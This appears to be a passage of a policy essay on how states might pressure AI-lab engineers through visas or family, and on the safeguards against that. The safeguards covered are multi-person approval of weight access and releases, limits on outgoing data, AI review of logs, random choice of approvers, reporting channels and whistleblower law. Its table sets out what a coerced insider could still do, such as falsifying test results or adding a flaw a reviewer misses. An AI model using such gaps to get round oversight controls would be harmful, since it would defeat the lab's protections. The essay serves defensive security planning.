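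According to DIGITIMES's *Microsoft's China AI teams face relocation amid US tightened restrictions*, the Chinese outlet Tencent reported instead that employees had to choose between relocation and termination. Microsoft's public statement is probably the better evidence of the formal terms. But Feng and Pan's source said the company had stopped hiring in China, so staying may not have looked secure.

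DIGITIMES added that Microsoft chose each destination and could help immediate family with visas. Visas for dependants usually cover a spouse and children, so many engineers would have left their parents in China. One team was rumoured to be going to Seattle, where an engineer on an L-1 would have depended on Microsoft for her immigration status. If the company had later applied for her labour certification and the application was still pending this October, the suspension would have stopped it. Moving would then have made her less vulnerable to China's exit bans but more vulnerable to the US government.

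Canada and the UK are more obvious destinations for someone who fears losing a US visa. *Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent* (Huang and Arnold, 2020) found that Canada had no annual limit on work permits and could issue them in as little as two weeks. Neither country had formal quotas on permanent residence, so an engineer born in India would not wait longer than one born in Norway. In 2023 Canada offered open work permits to 10,000 US H-1B holders, and applicants filled the places within two days.

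A firm with no British office can use the UK Expansion Worker visa to send a few people to open one. *How about the U.K. instead of the U.S.?* (Wilson, 2026) quotes an immigration lawyer who thinks the visa's lower costs and lighter paperwork make it worth considering for Canadian companies. The visa lasts two years at most and does not lead to permanent residence.

These governments can change their rules too. Canada cut its targets for new permanent residents in 2024, and in 2025 the British government proposed doubling the standard wait for permanent residence from five years to ten, with shorter waits for some highly paid and exceptional workers. Most foreign skilled workers in Britain depend on an employer with a sponsor licence, which the Home Office can revoke. If it did, the workers' permission to stay would normally end within 60 days unless they found another sponsor. A British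 official who wanted something from a laboratory could therefore threaten it much as Vice President Vance threatened Microsoft.

Moving abroad would not have helped Anthropic's foreign engineers in June, because the Commerce Department's order covered foreign persons anywhere. An Indian engineer would have lost access in Vancouver just as in San Francisco. Moving can also put a green card holder's US residence at risk, because officials can treat settling abroad as giving it up.

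An office abroad can help an engineer even if she never moves there. If she knows she could do the same work in Toronto, she has less reason to obey an official who threatens her US visa. This option is credible only if the Toronto office has secure computers and senior colleagues, which cost much more than a few desks.

### Limiting what one person can do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists coercing employees among the ways an attacker might gain access to the company's model weights. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights.

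Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For illustration, a thief could send a one-terabyte file in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hopes eventually to make them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed.

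| Control | What a pressured engineer could not do alone | What she could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Second approval for access to weights | Open them without giving a reason | Request access for real work, then misuse it |
| Limits on outgoing data | Send the weights out quickly | Explain a training method by telephone |
| Second review of code changes | Remove a safeguard unnoticed | Add a flaw that the reviewer misses |
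| Joint approval of releases | Release a model | Give the approvers a false test result |

A second approver is a weak check if she routinely trusts her colleagues. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop everyone. Its 2025 standard was not meant to stop "sophisticated" insiders, even those acting without a state's involvement, and Anthropic classed anyone who could request access to the weights as sophisticated.

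Anthropic has since announced stronger plans in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the company says it will log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. An AI reviewer has no visa or relatives for a state to threaten, but a state could still threaten the engineer who maintains it. Anthropic also recommends that, at the same threshold, every leading developer have controls that bind even its chief executive, but it does not promise to achieve this alone.

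Extra approvals take time, so Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes. Checking a safety test properly takes more work, because a second engineer may have to repeat the test instead of reading the first engineer's summary.

A rule that nobody may approve a release alone, whatever their immigration status, gives more protection than one that applies only to temporary visa holders. It also covers people who could be pressured in other ways, such as a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai. Restricting only visa holders would hold them back from senior work and show everyone whom the firm distrusts.

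Drawing the approvers at random makes it harder for a state to know whom to threaten. Suppose ten engineers are qualified to approve safety tests, the firm draws two for each model, and a state controls three of the ten. The state would control both approvers only about 7 percent of the time, so it could rarely force a dangerous model through. It would control at least one of them 53 percent of the time, so it could often block a release if both must agree. A firm that worries about delays could let a third engineer settle disagreements.

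At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, make the final decision on the company's risk reports and any model release plans that depend on them. They must then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. At least 200 employees receive the full report. An official could threaten both executives at once, but this disclosure would make it harder for them to hide a sudden change of mind.

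OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. Written reasons are most useful when a manager overrules the evidence, because colleagues can check the reasons against it. They are much less useful if an engineer has falsified the test result, since the manager's reasoning will then look sound.

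A separate committee with power to stop a release can also protect a firm from a pressured executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has that power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns on the company's governance. Such a committee offers no protection if executives can ignore it or withhold information from it.

### Reporting a threat

All these controls work better if the engineer tells someone about the threat. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. But the process is for breaches of the policy, and an engineer whom an official has threatened has not committed one.

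A channel for reporting threats would have to accept reports about any government, including the American one. The firm would be sensible to move an employee who reports a threat off sensitive work while it investigates, but employees are unlikely to come forward unless they keep their jobs, pay and immigration sponsorship. The firm could not promise complete secrecy, because a court might order it to hand over its records, so employees would do well to see their own lawyers before reporting.

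An employee who reports a threat anonymously is better protected from her colleagues than from the official who threatened her. If he asked only her for a favour and his superiors later question him about it, he will know that she reported him.

A firm can also look for unreported pressure by checking whether an unusual number of its visa cases are delayed. Suppose 5 percent of renewals normally take more than seven months. A firm with 40 pending should expect about two to take that long. The probability of eight or more doing so by chance is only about one in 1,400, assuming the cases are independent. If that many are delayed, the firm should ask competitors whether their cases are slow too, because a new rule or a staff shortage could delay many at once. This comparison could give the firm evidence that officials had singled it out, though it would not detect a threat to a single engineer.

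#### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in San Francisco would probably qualify. Her employer may not punish her for telling the authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and large developers must give such employees an anonymous way to report internally. A threat to her visa might not count as a catastrophic danger or a violation, unless the official making it was demanding that she approve a dangerous model.

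The state's general whistleblower law is broader and protects an employee who tells the police or a manager about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian* (2015), a California appeals court applied it to a dental worker who had reported a theft by a colleague, so the law also covers reports of wrongdoing by someone other than the employer. An engineer would therefore probably have a claim if her firm dismissed her for telling the FBI that a Chinese officer had threatened her.

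California extends these protections to workers whatever their immigration status and forbids employers to retaliate by threatening to contact immigration officials. But a state law cannot make the federal government renew a visa. A lawsuit over a dismissal can also take years, so an H-1B worker could win her case long after leaving the country.

Federal law forbids employers to punish H-1B workers for reporting violations of the programme's own rules, such as underpayment. If an employer does so and the worker loses her status, a 2017 regulation lets USCIS excuse the lapse when she applies to extend or change her status. USCIS can still refuse, and the regulation does not cover reports about AI safety or threats from a government.

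A victim of blackmail or extortion in the United States may qualify for a U visa, which can lead to a green card. She must have suffered substantial physical or mental abuse, and a law enforcement agency or another qualifying authority must certify her help with the investigation. The government can grant only 10,000 of these visas to victims each year, and applicants wait for years. An engineer who reported a foreign agent might eventually get one, but it would rarely arrive in time to replace an expiring H-1B. If a US official had made the threat, she would need another authority to certify her help in investigating him.
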